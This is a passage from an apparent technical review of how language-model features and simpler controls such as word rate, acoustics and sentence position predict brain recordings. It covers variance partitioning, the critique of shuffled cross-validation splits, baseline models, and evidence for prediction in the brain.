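Banded ridge can improve the fit, but it doesn't settle how much of the explained variance belongs to each group. Variance partitioning compares models with and without each group. For word rate ($W$) and surprisal ($S$), it calculates

$$\text{unique}(W) = R^2_{W,S} - R^2_S, \qquad \text{unique}(S) = R^2_{W,S} - R^2_W,$$

$$\text{shared} = R^2_W + R^2_S - R^2_{W,S}.$$

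Suppose word rate alone explains 0.10 of the variance in a voxel, surprisal alone explains 0.08, and both together explain 0.12. Word rate uniquely explains 0.04, surprisal uniquely explains 0.02, and the remaining 0.06 is shared. Three quarters of the variance that surprisal explains alone could therefore equally be attributed to word rate.

No regression can divide the 0.06 between total surprisal and the number of words. To see why, suppose two voxels were recorded without noise during the simplified story, one responding only to total surprisal and the other only to the number of words.

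| Voxel responds only to | Word rate alone | Surprisal alone | Both | Unique to word rate | Unique to surprisal | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Number of words | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.51 |

The shared variance is the same in both voxels, even though it comes from surprisal in one and word rate in the other. Only the variance unique to each predictor distinguishes them. Residualising surprisal against word rate removes about half of the variance that surprisal explains in the first voxel, even though that voxel responds only to surprisal.

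The partition also depends on how well researchers can estimate the joint model. If overfitting lowers its accuracy on new data from 0.12 to 0.11, surprisal's unique share falls from 0.02 to 0.01 and the shared part rises to 0.07. With thousands of embedding features and limited recordings, some of the variance labelled "shared" may be accuracy that the joint model lost to overfitting. The shared part can also be negative, when the joint model's accuracy exceeds the sum of the two features' separate accuracies.

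Some researchers remove the competing features from the brain data as well. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), which calls this orthogonalisation, first regresses one set of features out of both the other set and the fMRI responses, then fits one residual to the other. The scores are then fractions of the remaining variance, not the total. In the example with 0.02 unique to surprisal, removing word rate leaves 0.90 of the voxel's variance, so surprisal explains 0.02/0.90, or about 0.022, of what remains. The difference is small here but grows when the nuisance features explain a lot of the variance.

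### Residualised surprisal in the language network

Hari and colleagues applied residualisation to whole networks instead of single voxels. They used independent component analysis, which describes a series of scans as a sum of spatial maps, each with its own time course. Signals from voxels with large values in the same map tend to rise and fall together, so a map can correspond to a functional network even if nobody ran a separate test to locate it.

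For each of eight listeners, the researchers calculated 100 components from about half an hour of scanning during three stories. They then kept the maps fixed and fitted encoding models to the components' activity during 22 other stories. They identified each component by comparing the locations of the top 1% of voxels in its map with reference maps of known networks.

With word rate, surprisal and embeddings all in the model, average accuracy on the test story was about 0.59 for the auditory network, 0.52 for the language network and 0.18 for the visual network. Accuracy was slightly lower in cross-validation across stories, perhaps because the test recordings were averaged over repeated hearings. A standard classifier labelled none of the best-predicted components as head movement or other artefacts.

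Word rate alone strongly predicted responses in the auditory network and moderately predicted those in the language network. Residualised surprisal predicted responses better in the language network than in the auditory network, though Hari and colleagues describe its effect as relatively modest. Neither predicted much in the visual network, which served as a control because the listeners had nothing relevant to look at.

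Residualised surprisal predicted the language network better than the auditory network. If it reflected only leftover word rate, it should have predicted the auditory network best, because word rate had its strongest effect there. One would expect the language network to respond to the content of the words, so this contrast is better evidence for a surprisal effect than the accuracy of residualised surprisal alone.

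But word frequency could produce the same contrast. Removing word rate does not remove the effect of word frequency, because two volumes with six words each can contain common words or rare ones. Shain and colleagues found surprisal effects with frequency in the model, which makes this explanation less likely, although their results come from different stories and older models of surprisal.

The control also leaves out loudness, the spectrum of the sound, and pauses. A volume with four words could contain slow, steady speech or fast speech followed by half a second of silence. The weak result in the auditory network is some evidence against a purely acoustic explanation, but a regression with acoustic features would test that explanation directly.

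Hari and colleagues residualised surprisal but not the embeddings, so the accuracy of 0.52 doesn't show how much the embeddings add beyond word rate when predicting responses in the language network. In some widely used benchmark data, position and word rate are competitive with embeddings as predictors of brain responses.

### From timing to sound

Word rate measures the timing of words rather than their sound. A sentence has the same word rate whether the speaker whispers or shouts it, as long as it takes the same time. Word rate can predict auditory activity because more words usually bring more syllables and less silence, but other features describe the sound more directly.

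| Control | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Word rate | Words per scan volume | Loudness, pitch, word length and the position of pauses |
| Envelope | Changes in loudness | Pitch and the identity of speech sounds |
| Spectrogram | Energy at different frequencies over time | The words that the sounds form |
| Phonemes | Which speech sounds occur | The speaker's voice and manner of pronunciation |
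| Speech-model embeddings | A learned mixture of sound and language | Fine acoustic detail, especially in later layers |

Coopmans, de Hoop and colleagues (2025) recorded magnetic brain activity from 24 people listening to Dutch stories. Their paper, *Language-specific neural dynamics extend syntax into the time domain*, gives two reasons to control for acoustics. Linguistic features can correlate with the sound, so an apparent response to language may be a response to acoustics. The brain's response to sound is also orders of magnitude larger than its response to linguistic features, so unmodelled acoustic activity can hide a real linguistic effect. Adding acoustic features to the regression can therefore weaken an apparent linguistic effect or make a real one easier to detect.

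In *Brain Treebank*, Wang, Yaari and colleagues (2024) recorded from electrodes inside the brains of ten young epilepsy patients who watched Hollywood films. Their regression combined GPT-2 surprisal with 15 other features that might explain the responses, including volume, pitch, word length, visual motion and the number of faces on screen. Among electrodes in the temporal lobe, the word's position in the sentence, its part of speech and the change in volume had the largest average weights.

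About 16% of all electrodes still responded to words after Wang and colleagues controlled for the sound and the picture. This is good evidence that some responses to words go beyond these sensory features. But the 16% is the share of electrodes whose activity changed around the start of a word, so it doesn't show how many responded to surprisal.

### Speech models as controls

Neural networks trained on audio can describe speech in far more detail than an envelope can. They compute embeddings from the recording itself, which a language model working from a transcript does not receive. If language-model features still improve predictions when the regression includes speech-model embeddings, the improvement is hard to attribute to simple acoustics.

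The opposite result is harder to interpret, because speech models learn about language as well as sound. Shimizu and colleagues examined the speech models Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM using recordings from electrodes on the brain surface of nine people listening to a half-hour podcast. They compared the models' embeddings with simpler features for sound, speech presence, phonemes, grammar and meaning. The meaning features were GPT-4's answers to the same 56 yes-or-no questions about each word, such as whether it involves personal values or beliefs.

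The simpler features accounted for more than 95% of the variance that the speech models explained in the earliest layers, and more than 75% in the last layers. The models' success therefore comes mostly from familiar properties of speech, though these properties include grammar and meaning.

Shimizu and colleagues then tested whether the speech models contained information about meaning that predicts brain activity. The answers to the 56 questions explained some activity that sound, phonemes and grammar did not, most clearly in part of Broca's area. This unique share shrank when the researchers added speech-model embeddings, so the embeddings must have contained some of the same information about meaning. The overlap remained when they also controlled for word frequency, surprisal and entropy, and it was greater for larger speech models.

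A late layer is therefore a poor acoustic control, because it misses some of the sound, and controlling for it also removes some of the effect of language. In HuBERT, the earliest vectors captured 90% of the variance that the spectrogram could explain. This fell to 61% in later layers, while the vectors captured more of what grammar and meaning could explain. An early layer combined with a spectrogram would be a more selective control.

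In *Mind the Gap*, Han, Cho and colleagues (2025) use fMRI data to illustrate the difficulty of separating language from acoustics. They predicted brain activity in three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of stories, using LLaMA for the text and the last layer of Whisper's audio encoder for the sound. They then labelled each well-predicted voxel by whether the largest part of its explained variance was shared by both models, unique to LLaMA or unique to Whisper. The shared part was largest in 68.5% of these voxels, LLaMA's in 21.4% and Whisper's in 10.1%. Even in Broca's area, the shared part was largest in 88.2% of them.

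Han and colleagues interpret this as widespread joint processing of sound and meaning, but shared variance shows only that the two sets of features predict some of the same activity. A voxel that responds only to meaning would have a large shared part if both models represent meaning, and Shimizu and colleagues found that Whisper's last layers do. The percentages are also based on each voxel's largest share, so a voxel labelled "shared" can still have a substantial unique response to language.

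A comparison of GPT-2 with the speech model Wav2Vec2.0 found even less predictive power unique to the language model. *Do self-supervised speech and language models extract similar representations as human brain?* used recordings from electrodes on the brain surface of 16 people who listened to 599 sentences. It extracted the 50 pairs of feature combinations that correlated most strongly between the two models. These combinations accounted for most of the brain activity that the two models could predict together. Wav2Vec2.0's remaining features added some predictive power, but GPT-2's added little.

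The two models shared mainly contextual information, so acoustic overlap alone doesn't explain GPT-2's success in these recordings. However, the participants heard single, unrelated sentences, and most of the electrodes were in or near areas that process speech sounds. GPT-2 might contribute more in language areas during a long story, where it can use many earlier sentences.

### Joint controls in a study of children

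*Contextual language representations link narrative processing to language and literacy in children* controls for more than word rate. The children listened to a four-minute Cantonese story. Researchers divided its text into 732 short spans, mostly single Chinese characters, and calculated surprisal and entropy with Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model.

They fitted one regression for each of 16 children. Each regression included surprisal, entropy, the measure of contextual change and four speech controls: the density of the text spans, their duration, the number of tokens in them and the loudness of the recording. Span density serves as the control for word rate. Other regressors covered head movement, slow drift and signals from parts of the brain without nerve cell bodies.

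The researchers standardised surprisal across the spans before placing it in time, which included subtracting the average from every value. This removes most of the overlap with span density that comes from summation, even before span density is added to the regression.

With these controls, the negative weights for surprisal were significant in 14 regions and the positive weights for entropy in 16. Speech rate is therefore unlikely to explain the negative weights. But the controls do not include character frequency or pitch, and Cantonese uses pitch to distinguish words.

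The study's second analysis predicted brain activity from Gemma's embeddings. The researchers removed the four speech controls and other nuisance features from both the embeddings and the brain data, then measured how much the embeddings reduced the remaining squared error:

$$R^2_{\text{partial}} = \frac{\text{error with controls only} - \text{error with embeddings added}}{\text{error with controls only}}.$$

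The average was 0.0165 in the best-predicted quarter of voxels in each region and reached 0.072 in a left parietal region. These averages are somewhat too high because the researchers selected and scored the voxels using the same held-out correlations.

The embeddings' contribution is also uncertain because each model was trained and tested on the same story. It learned its weights from 22 children's responses and then predicted another child's. With 1,536 feature columns for only 324 time points, it could largely learn the children's average response at each moment of the story, and many other sets of features might have allowed this too. The positive scores show that children responded alike in ways the speech controls did not explain, but the models would have to be tested on a new story to show that the embeddings capture why.

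### What linear controls miss

Residualising and joint regression remove only linear relationships. If faster speech contains more predictable words, total surprisal rises with word rate but gradually levels off. Using the earlier estimate of 0.26 bits per extra word, and writing $d$ for the difference between $n$ and its average of six, the expected total is

$$E[S \mid n] = 30 + 3.44\,d - 0.26\,d^2.$$

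Linear residualisation removes the term with $d$ but leaves the one with $d^2$. If an auditory region responds to the number of words and its response levels off when speech is very fast, residualised surprisal will correlate positively with its activity even if the region does not respond to surprisal. The correlation between the residual and the levelling-off part of the response would be only about 0.15 in this example, but effects of residualised surprisal are often small too.

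Researchers can reduce this risk by comparing stretches of speech with equal word rates, or by letting the controls have nonlinear effects, for example by adding squared word rate to the regression. Han and colleagues found that a small neural network predicted brain activity from two models' features somewhat better than a linear regression on the same features, with average squared correlations of 4.29% and 4.10%. Some relationships between these features and brain activity may therefore be nonlinear, but the network needs more data than linear regression and can overfit.

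### When controls remove linguistic signal

Stricter controls make an acoustic explanation less likely, but they can also remove part of a real effect of language. A speaker may take longer over a word, and perhaps change its loudness, partly because the word is unexpected. Controlling for duration and loudness then also removes whatever part of the brain's response to surprisal varies with them. Without these controls, researchers may mistake a response to a longer sound for a response to an unexpected word.

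Surprisal on its own measures how well unexpectedness, together with everything that usually accompanies it, predicts brain activity. Its unique contribution is how much it improves prediction when added to the chosen controls. This can underestimate the contribution of linguistic prediction if the controls contain linguistic information, or overestimate it if they omit something important, such as word frequency. For example, if surprisal's contribution drops from 0.08 to 0.02 after word rate is added, that doesn't mean word rate caused three quarters of the original effect.

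Changing the stimulus can separate the features in a way that statistics cannot. When words arrive at a constant rate, $\sigma_n$ is zero, and total surprisal varies only because the words differ. Many reading experiments do this by showing each word for the same length of time. Recorded speech could be made to do the same by adjusting the words and pauses, but it would sound less natural and lose some of the timing cues that speakers normally provide.

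## Apparent fit from shuffled data, position and word rate

Showing text at a fixed pace removes differences in word rate but not every effect of timing. A reader's brain activity during one sentence resembles the activity during the next, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. Activity can also rise or fall steadily over a passage. A re-analysis published in 2026 shows that these effects account for much of the field's most cited evidence that language models resemble the brain.

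### The comparison of 43 models

In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) compared 43 models, from static embeddings such as GloVe to transformers such as GPT-2 and BERT. They used the datasets Pereira2018, Blank2014 and Fedorenko2016 (electrode recordings of people reading 52 eight-word sentences), and analysed only language-responsive sites in each.

A model's score was the correlation between predicted and measured activity, divided by the noise ceiling. GPT2-XL did best overall, scoring close to 100% in the two reading datasets, Pereira2018 and Fedorenko2016, and 32% in Blank2014, where people listened to stories. The ceilings were low, at 0.32 for Pereira2018, 0.17 for Fedorenko2016 and 0.20 for Blank2014. A score of 100% in Pereira2018 means a correlation of about 0.32, which explains about a tenth of the measured variance. The 32% in Blank2014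 means a correlation of about 0.06, which explains less than half a percent.

Models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44, but performance on other language tests, such as judging grammaticality, did not correlate with brain scores. Models that did well on one dataset tended to do well on the others. Untrained networks with random weights also did surprisingly well, with untrained GPT2-XL averaging about 51% across the three datasets.

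Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction, and that the transformer architecture may itself produce brain-like representations. They wrote that AI research was "rapidly converging on architectures that might capture key aspects of language processing" in the brain.

### Neighbours in time

Samples of brain activity recorded close together in time tend to be similar (temporal autocorrelation). Some of this similarity comes from the text, because neighbouring sentences share a topic. The rest can come from the slow blood response, the scanner, or a reader whose attention wanders for half a minute. In Pereira2018, a filter removed changes slower than about one cycle in 200 seconds. A four-sentence passage took about 36 seconds, so anything that raised or lowered activity for a whole passage could remain in the data.

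Schrimpf and colleagues fitted each regression to 80% of the samples, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this five times. According to Hadidi and colleagues, Schrimpf's team assigned samples to the two sets without regard to which ones were neighbours. Shuffled splits like these can put one sentence of a four-sentence passage in the test data and the other three in the training data, whereas contiguous splits keep the whole passage together.

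A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a fraction $a$ of a voxel's variance comes from a level of activity that all the sentences of a passage share, and the rest is independent from sentence to sentence. If $m$ sentences of the passage are in the training data, their average predicts the held-out sentence with a correlation of

$$r = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a + (1-a)/m}}.$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $m = 3$, the correlation is 0.29, close to the ceiling of 0.32 in Pereira2018. The prediction depends only on which sentences belong together, not on their words. If the whole passage is in the test data, the method has nothing to average and its score is zero.

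An embedding can incidentally contain the same information. A contextual model's embedding of a sentence also depends on the earlier sentences in the passage, so sentences from one passage tend to have similar vectors. A regression with 1,600 features and a few hundred samples can use that similarity to identify the passage and predict the average brain activity for it. If that average is specific to one reader, predicting it can even raise a score above the ceiling, which Schrimpf and colleagues estimated from other people's responses.

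### A model without any language

Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline, the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM), that encodes only which samples are neighbours. It first gives each sample its own feature, so the 384 sentences of one Pereira2018 experiment get 384 features. It then blurs these features within each passage. The second sentence of a passage might have a value of 1 on its own feature, about 0.6 on those of the first and third sentences, about 0.1 on that of the fourth, and zero on the features of every other passage.

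Computing these features doesn't require the text. They are designed to be useless under contiguous splits, because the features of a held-out passage are zero throughout the training data and the regression learns no weights for them. Hadidi and colleagues tried 48 amounts of blurring and kept the best, to match the choice among GPT2-XL's 48 layers.

Under shuffled splits, OASM predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better in all three datasets. This was true whether GPT2-XL's features for a sentence came from its last token, the mean of its tokens or their sum. Ridge regression, which suits GPT2-XL's many features better than the unpenalised regression used in the 2021 study, narrowed the gap in Pereira2018 but didn't make GPT2-XL significantly better than OASM in any dataset.

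Equal scores could still come from different parts of the brain's response, so they also put both sets of features into one regression. OASM accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in Pereira2018, over 50% in Fedorenko2016 and nearly all of it in Blank2014. The share was smallest in the electrode recordings of Fedorenko2016, probably because electrical activity is less autocorrelated than the blood response. It was largest in Blank2014, which has a sample every two seconds instead of every eight. A forerunner of the study, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), found that OASM explained 103.6 times as much variance in Blank2014 as GPT2-XL did.

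OASM's success doesn't mean that all of this variance is noise. Sentences from one passage have related meanings, and some of the activity they share must be a response to those meanings, but shuffled splits can't show how much.

With contiguous splits, OASM's scores fell to zero, while GPT2-XL's dropped but stayed above zero. The above-zero result is clear for the two reading datasets but less clear for Blank2014, where the reported p-value for ridge regression is 0.034. An approximate version of the test gives that value when four listeners score above zero and the fifth scores exactly zero, but the exact value for that pattern is 0.0625. Feghhi and colleagues had found GPT2-XL no better than chance on this dataset, using last-token vectors and testing each brain region separately.

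Shuffled splits also inflate scores in larger datasets. Binhuraib and colleagues compared ways of splitting two story-listening datasets, Narratives and *The Little Prince*, and in both, shuffled splits gave substantially higher scores than contiguous ones. Scores fell further when they also discarded samples next to the boundary between training and test data, where even a contiguous split leaves a few neighbouring samples on opposite sides.

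### Changed conclusions about layers and models

Shuffling adds more to some scores than to others, so it can distort comparisons between layers or models. Hadidi and colleagues measured how well each layer of GPT2-XL predicted brain activity under both kinds of split, then correlated the two sets of scores.

| Dataset | Correlation of layer profiles (last token, mean, sum) | Best layers, shuffled | Best layers, contiguous |
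|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | −0.60, −0.86, −0.85 | Early and late | Intermediate |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.61, 0.57, 0.52 | Later intermediate | Early intermediate |
| Blank2014 | 0.46, −0.65, −0.44 | Later intermediate | Early |

In Pereira2018, the layers that scored best under shuffled splits were among the worst under contiguous splits. The contiguous scores peaked in the middle layers, which agrees with most other studies. Schrimpf and colleagues' 2021 paper also shows a peak in the middle to late layers for this dataset. But Feghhi and colleagues note that the scores released with that paper's code have the opposite pattern, with the best layers at the two ends, and they could not explain the discrepancy.

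The ranking of models changed too. The 2021 study had found that unidirectional transformers such as GPT-2 fitted brain data better than bidirectional ones such as BERT, which also use the words that follow. This seemed to favour models that process language in the order people hear it. Hadidi and colleagues repeated the comparison with 44 models, including newer ones from the Llama-3.2 family and recurrent networks of similar size. With contiguous splits and the best pooling method for each model, unidirectional transformers had no consistent advantage over bidirectional or recurrent networks.

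The pooling method also had a large effect. In Pereira2018, with contiguous splits and last-token pooling, a unidirectional transformer scored significantly higher than a bidirectional one in 51.1% of pairwise comparisons. With mean pooling, sum pooling or the best method for each model, the figure was below 10%. The last token of each sentence is a full stop. GPT-2 has to predict the next sentence from that position, so its vector there needs to summarise the preceding text. BERT is trained to fill in missing words using context from both sides, which depends less on a summary stored at the full stop. The difference in scores therefore plausibly reflects where each network stores information rather than how closely it resembles a brain.

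Hadidi and colleagues also retested the link between next-word prediction and brain scores, using the 2021 study's measurements of prediction ability for the 36 models that the two studies shared. With contiguous splits, better predictors had higher brain scores only if the comparison included the two static embeddings, which are poor at both. Among the 34 contextual models, the correlation was not significant in any dataset with any pooling method. With shuffled splits, it appeared in 6 of 12 tests.

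Two extreme models can create such a correlation. Suppose prediction ability and brain score are unrelated among 34 models, and two more models lie four standard deviations below the average on both. The correlation across all 36 is about 0.47, which would easily pass a significance test but show only that two old models are worse than the rest.

The rankings also did not agree across datasets. When every model used the same pooling method and the static embeddings were excluded, only one of nine comparisons between datasets showed a significant correlation. Even when rankings do agree, the agreement cannot rule out a flaw that all the datasets share, because a model whose vectors identify passages well will do so in any dataset with shuffled splits. Schrimpf and colleagues had taken such agreement as evidence that their scores were not specific to one dataset.

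### Position and word rate

Contiguous splits remove the advantage of knowing a sample's neighbours, but features can still predict activity in a new passage for uninteresting reasons. If activity is always higher at the start of a passage, a model that encodes position will predict this in passages it has never seen. Hadidi and colleagues therefore built a second baseline from position and word rate, adapted to each dataset:

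- For Pereira2018, it contains the sentence's place in the passage, first to fourth, and its number of words.
- For Fedorenko2016, where words appeared one at a time, it contains the word's place in the sentence, including a signal that rises steadily from the first word to the eighth.
- For Blank2014, it contains the number of words in each two-second stretch and signals that rise from the start of the story and then stay constant.

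With contiguous splits, this baseline matched the static embeddings in Pereira2018, rivalled the contextual models in Fedorenko2016 and outperformed them in Blank2014. Hadidi and colleagues then added GloVe to the baseline for Pereira2018 because the two together did better than either alone.

To find how much of GPT2-XL's success such a baseline accounts for, they fitted the baseline, GPT2-XL and both together, and calculated

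$$\Omega = \left(1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{baseline}}}{R^2_{\text{GPT2-XL}}}\right)\times 100\%.$$

The numerator is the variance that GPT2-XL explains beyond the baseline. Suppose GPT2-XL alone explains 0.030 of the variance, the baseline alone explains 0.025, and both together explain 0.031. GPT2-XL then adds 0.006, which is 20% of what it explains alone, so the baseline accounts for the other 80%.

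If overfitting made the joint model do worse than GPT2-XL alone, Hadidi and colleagues used GPT2-XL's score in its place, since the baseline would otherwise get credit for the joint model's failure. They treated negative gains as zero. (The formula printed in the paper takes the smaller of the gain and zero where the text describes the larger.)

| Dataset | Baseline | Share of GPT2-XL's variance accounted for | Sites where GPT2-XL added significantly |
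|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | Position, word rate and GloVe | Over 85% | About 3.4% of voxels |
| Fedorenko2016 | Position and word rate | Over 80% | About 4.7% of electrodes |
| Blank2014 | Position and word rate | Nearly 100% | None of 60 regions |

RoBERTa-Large, a Llama model and a recurrent network gave similar results, so they are not peculiar to GPT2-XL.

### What the shares mean

The three percentages are similar but support different conclusions. In Pereira2018, much of the share comes from GloVe, which represents word meanings. In their earlier analysis, Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence position and length accounted for about 39% of the variance GPT2-XL explained in the 384-sentence experiment and 61% in the 243-sentence one. Adding static word embeddings raised these figures to 81% and 90%. A large part of GPT2-XL's fit to this dataset therefore overlaps with the meanings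 of individual words, which is a modest finding about language but not an artefact.

Context explains little beyond the baseline. Feghhi and colleagues also added features for the sense of ambiguous words and for sentence structure, and each contributed only a few percentage points. Still, in the 2026 analysis, GPT2-XL with last-token or sum pooling predicted Pereira2018 significantly better than the baseline with GloVe, so the trained network does contain some predictive information that the baseline lacks.

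In Fedorenko2016, position may track a real process. The researchers who collected the data found that activity at many electrodes builds up over a sentence, and interpreted this as readers putting together the sentence's meaning. A signal that rises with position predicts the build-up without describing its cause. Hadidi and colleagues accept that the position effects in both reading datasets could reflect linguistic content, a representation of position itself, or both.

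The "nearly 100%" figure for Blank2014 is a share of the variance that GPT2-XL explains, which is close to zero, so a tiny error can change the figure completely. What GPT2-XL did predict was largely the drift at the beginning of each story, which Antonello and colleagues avoided by leaving out the first 100 seconds.

Like any variance partition, the share measures only overlap. In the example, GPT2-XL alone scores 0.030, the baseline 0.025, and the two together 0.031. The baseline adds only 0.001 to GPT2-XL, so GPT2-XL accounts for 96% of what the baseline explains. One could report either this figure or the share. Hadidi and colleagues give priority to the simpler features, which is reasonable when testing the claim that GPT2-XL fits because of something sophisticated. If a few numbers for position and length predict the same activity, the fit is not evidence for that claim.

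Overfitting may also put GPT2-XL at a disadvantage to position and length, which together need only five features. In the smaller Pereira2018 experiment, Feghhi and colleagues found that GPT2-XL explained 0.037 of the variance, while position and length explained 0.031. They acknowledge that the gap might be much wider with several hours of recordings per person.

### Why untrained networks did well

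Position and word rate explain the untrained networks' fit more completely. The baseline predicted brain activity about as well as untrained GPT2-XL in every dataset and accounted for over 98% of the variance that the untrained network explained. Adding the untrained network to the baseline didn't significantly improve predictions for any voxel, electrode or region.

Feghhi and colleagues worked out how a network with random weights represents these properties. GPT-2 adds a vector to each token's embedding that depends only on the token's position in the text. Before training, these position vectors are random but the same for every passage. The second sentence of one passage occupies roughly the same positions as the second sentence of another, so the sums of their position vectors are similar.

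Sentence length enters through a function called GELU, which the network applies inside each layer. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. If its inputs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its outputs have a mean of

$$E[z\,\Phi(z)] = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.28,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The layer therefore adds a similar constant component to every token, whatever the word. Summing over a sentence of twenty tokens gives twice as much of it as summing over ten, and a linear regression can read off the length.

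A control in the 2021 study fits this explanation. Schrimpf and colleagues gave each word a fixed random vector as long as GPT2-XL's, and these vectors scored below 15% of the ceiling on average. The researchers concluded that a large number of features was not enough and that the architecture must contribute something. The architecture does contribute information about position, which fixed vectors lack, but a page number would also provide that information.

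Training still matters in some datasets. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained copies of the smallest GPT-2 on simple English stories or on computer code, and compared them with copies that had random weights. The test data for Pereira2018, Blank2014 and Fedorenko2016 were whole passages, stories or sentences, and Parra averaged the scores over all twelve layers instead of picking the best one.

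| Dataset | Random weights | Trained on code | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 (243 sentences) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| 1,000 separate sentences | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank2014 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

In the first two rows, every model trained on English outscored every random one, though with only three random networks the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The advantage of English over code was significant after the same correction. In Fedorenko2016, training on English added nothing, as expected if the models mainly predict the steady rise across each sentence. The correlation was higher there (0.170) than in Pereira2018 (0.122), but only the Pereira2018 figure includes a gain from learning English. Parra therefore recommends reporting how far a model exceeds an untrained copy of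 itself.

### How far the criticism reaches

Samuel Nastase, who works on encoding models of long stories, reviewed a preprint of the re-analysis in *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025). He agrees that researchers should basically never use shuffled splits for this kind of data. He mainly worries that readers will take the correction as a judgment on the whole field. The groups whose papers he checked, including those of Huth, King and Hasson, had used contiguous splits or a separate test story, and word-rate controls were already common.

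Nastase also considers the three datasets unusual. They have ten, five and five participants, and two of them consist of isolated sentences or short passages, which may make it hard to detect the benefit of a language model's use of context. The analysis covers only the areas that the language localizer selects. A localizer finds voxels that respond strongly to sentences in general, while an encoding model needs voxels whose response differs from one sentence to the next. The localizer would select a voxel that responds strongly and equally to every sentence, but embeddings would have little variation to predict there. Hadidi and colleagues reply that activity in these areas does vary reliably between sentences, but they accept that position and word rate might predict activity less well elsewhere in the brain.

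The published paper is more careful than the preprint in several ways that reviewers had requested. Hadidi and colleagues replaced the phrase "illusions of alignment" in the title with the claim that spurious alignment "can emerge". They also standardised features using only the training data, whereas the preprint used the whole dataset before splitting it, which leaks a little information from the test data. In a survey of earlier work, they identified eight studies with shuffled splits, only one of which clearly reported this. Among 28 studies that used other datasets, they found shuffled splits in only one.

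They limit their conclusions to the three datasets and leave open the possibility that models that predict the next word better may also fit the brain better in other data. Nastase points to Caucheteux and King (2022), who found such a link in fMRI recordings of 100 people and magnetic recordings of 95, and to Antonello and Huth (2024), who found it in people who had each heard five hours of stories. Hadidi and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mixed but leaning positive, especially for large samples and long stories. Whether the link would mean that the brain predicts words is a separate question.

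Binhuraib and colleagues later found that, in all three of their story datasets, embeddings from GPT-2 and Pythia predicted activity in the language network better than word rate did. But they scored the two kinds of feature separately, so the result doesn't show how much the embeddings add to a regression that already includes word rate and position.

Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, applied a stricter test to electrode recordings of people watching films or listening to a podcast. Each language-model result had to beat the best of several controls, including random features with the same autocorrelation and the model's own features shifted in time. Of 432 combinations of model, layer, dataset and scoring method, 67 passed. Using the highest of several noisy control scores tends to make the threshold too high, so the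 test may reject some real effects. But the 432 combinations reuse the same few participants, and the models' advantage over the controls was not consistent when Jia averaged within people. Some of the fit survives strong controls, but a positive score obtained without them is little guide to how much.

### What to check in an encoding study

The way a study divides its data matters most, but many papers don't report it. "Five-fold cross-validation" can mean either kind of split. A reader should look for a statement that whole passages, stories or scanning runs were held out for testing and, if the training and test data come from the same recording, that there was a gap between them. Kauf and colleagues argued in 2024 that shuffling exposes the regression to a wider range of topics. That is an advantage, but Pereira2018 has three or four passages on each topic, so Hadidi and colleagues could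 hold out whole passages and still train on others about the same topic. Nastase suggests harder tests for studies that make stronger claims, such as predicting responses to words that never occur in the training data.

Models may rank differently under a different pooling method. This matters most for fMRI, where each sample covers many tokens, and hardly at all for electrode recordings with a separate response for every word. A study that uses only the last token can still show that a model predicts brain activity, but not that one type of network predicts it better than another.

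Baselines should include position as well as word rate, because few studies have controlled for position. Both belong in the same regression as the embeddings, with their own penalty, and the relevant result is how much the embeddings add. If the claim is about what the model has learned, an untrained copy of the network is also a useful comparison. Raw correlations also matter, because a model can explain a large share of a tiny variance while predicting very little activity.

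A study that reports the best of 48 layers should choose that layer on data separate from the test data. Hadidi and colleagues chose it on the test data, as the 2021 study did, and gave their baselines the same number of attempts. They got nearly identical results when they chose the layer on validation data instead.

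## Whether a good fit shows that the brain predicts the next word

Some of the fit between language models and brain activity remains under strict controls. Many researchers take this as a sign that the brain predicts the next word, as language models learn to do. The idea agrees with predictive coding, an older theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its errors. For language, the theory's boldest claim is that the brain begins to represent a word before the listener hears it, which is called pre-activation.

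The evidence that the brain predicts the next word comes from brain activity after unexpected words, activity before a word that seems to reflect which word is coming, and how well networks trained on next-word prediction fit brain data. The main studies did not use shuffled splits, as Nastase, a co-author of one, notes in *Open reviews*, so shuffled splits do not explain these results. Researchers still dispute whether a brain that predicts nothing could produce the same results.

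### Activity after an unexpected word

Surprisal predicts activity in the language network even when the regression also includes word rate and word frequency. In their review, Zhang and colleagues treat such effects as evidence that the brain predicts continuously during comprehension. But the same effects would appear if listeners predicted nothing and found unexpected words harder to integrate. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) add in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* that Hale originally proposed surprisal as a measure of grammatical integration difficulty, not of prediction.

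In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) tried to link the brain's response after a word to a prediction made before it. They recorded from electrodes on the brains of nine epilepsy patients who listened to a half-hour podcast. Before a word began, activity was higher when GPT-2's prediction for that word had lower entropy, meaning that the probability was concentrated on fewer words. After the word began, activity rose with the word's surprisal, most strongly at about 400 milliseconds. Each result held after the researchers controlled for the other measure.

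Difficulty integrating a word can't explain brain activity before it. However, GPT-2's certainty about the next word depends entirely on words the listener has already heard. The model assigns nearly all the probability to "much" after "thank you very", but spreads the probability over many more words after "she opened the". The phrases also differ in meaning, grammar and sound, and any of these differences could change brain activity before the next word arrives.

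### Activity that anticipates a particular word

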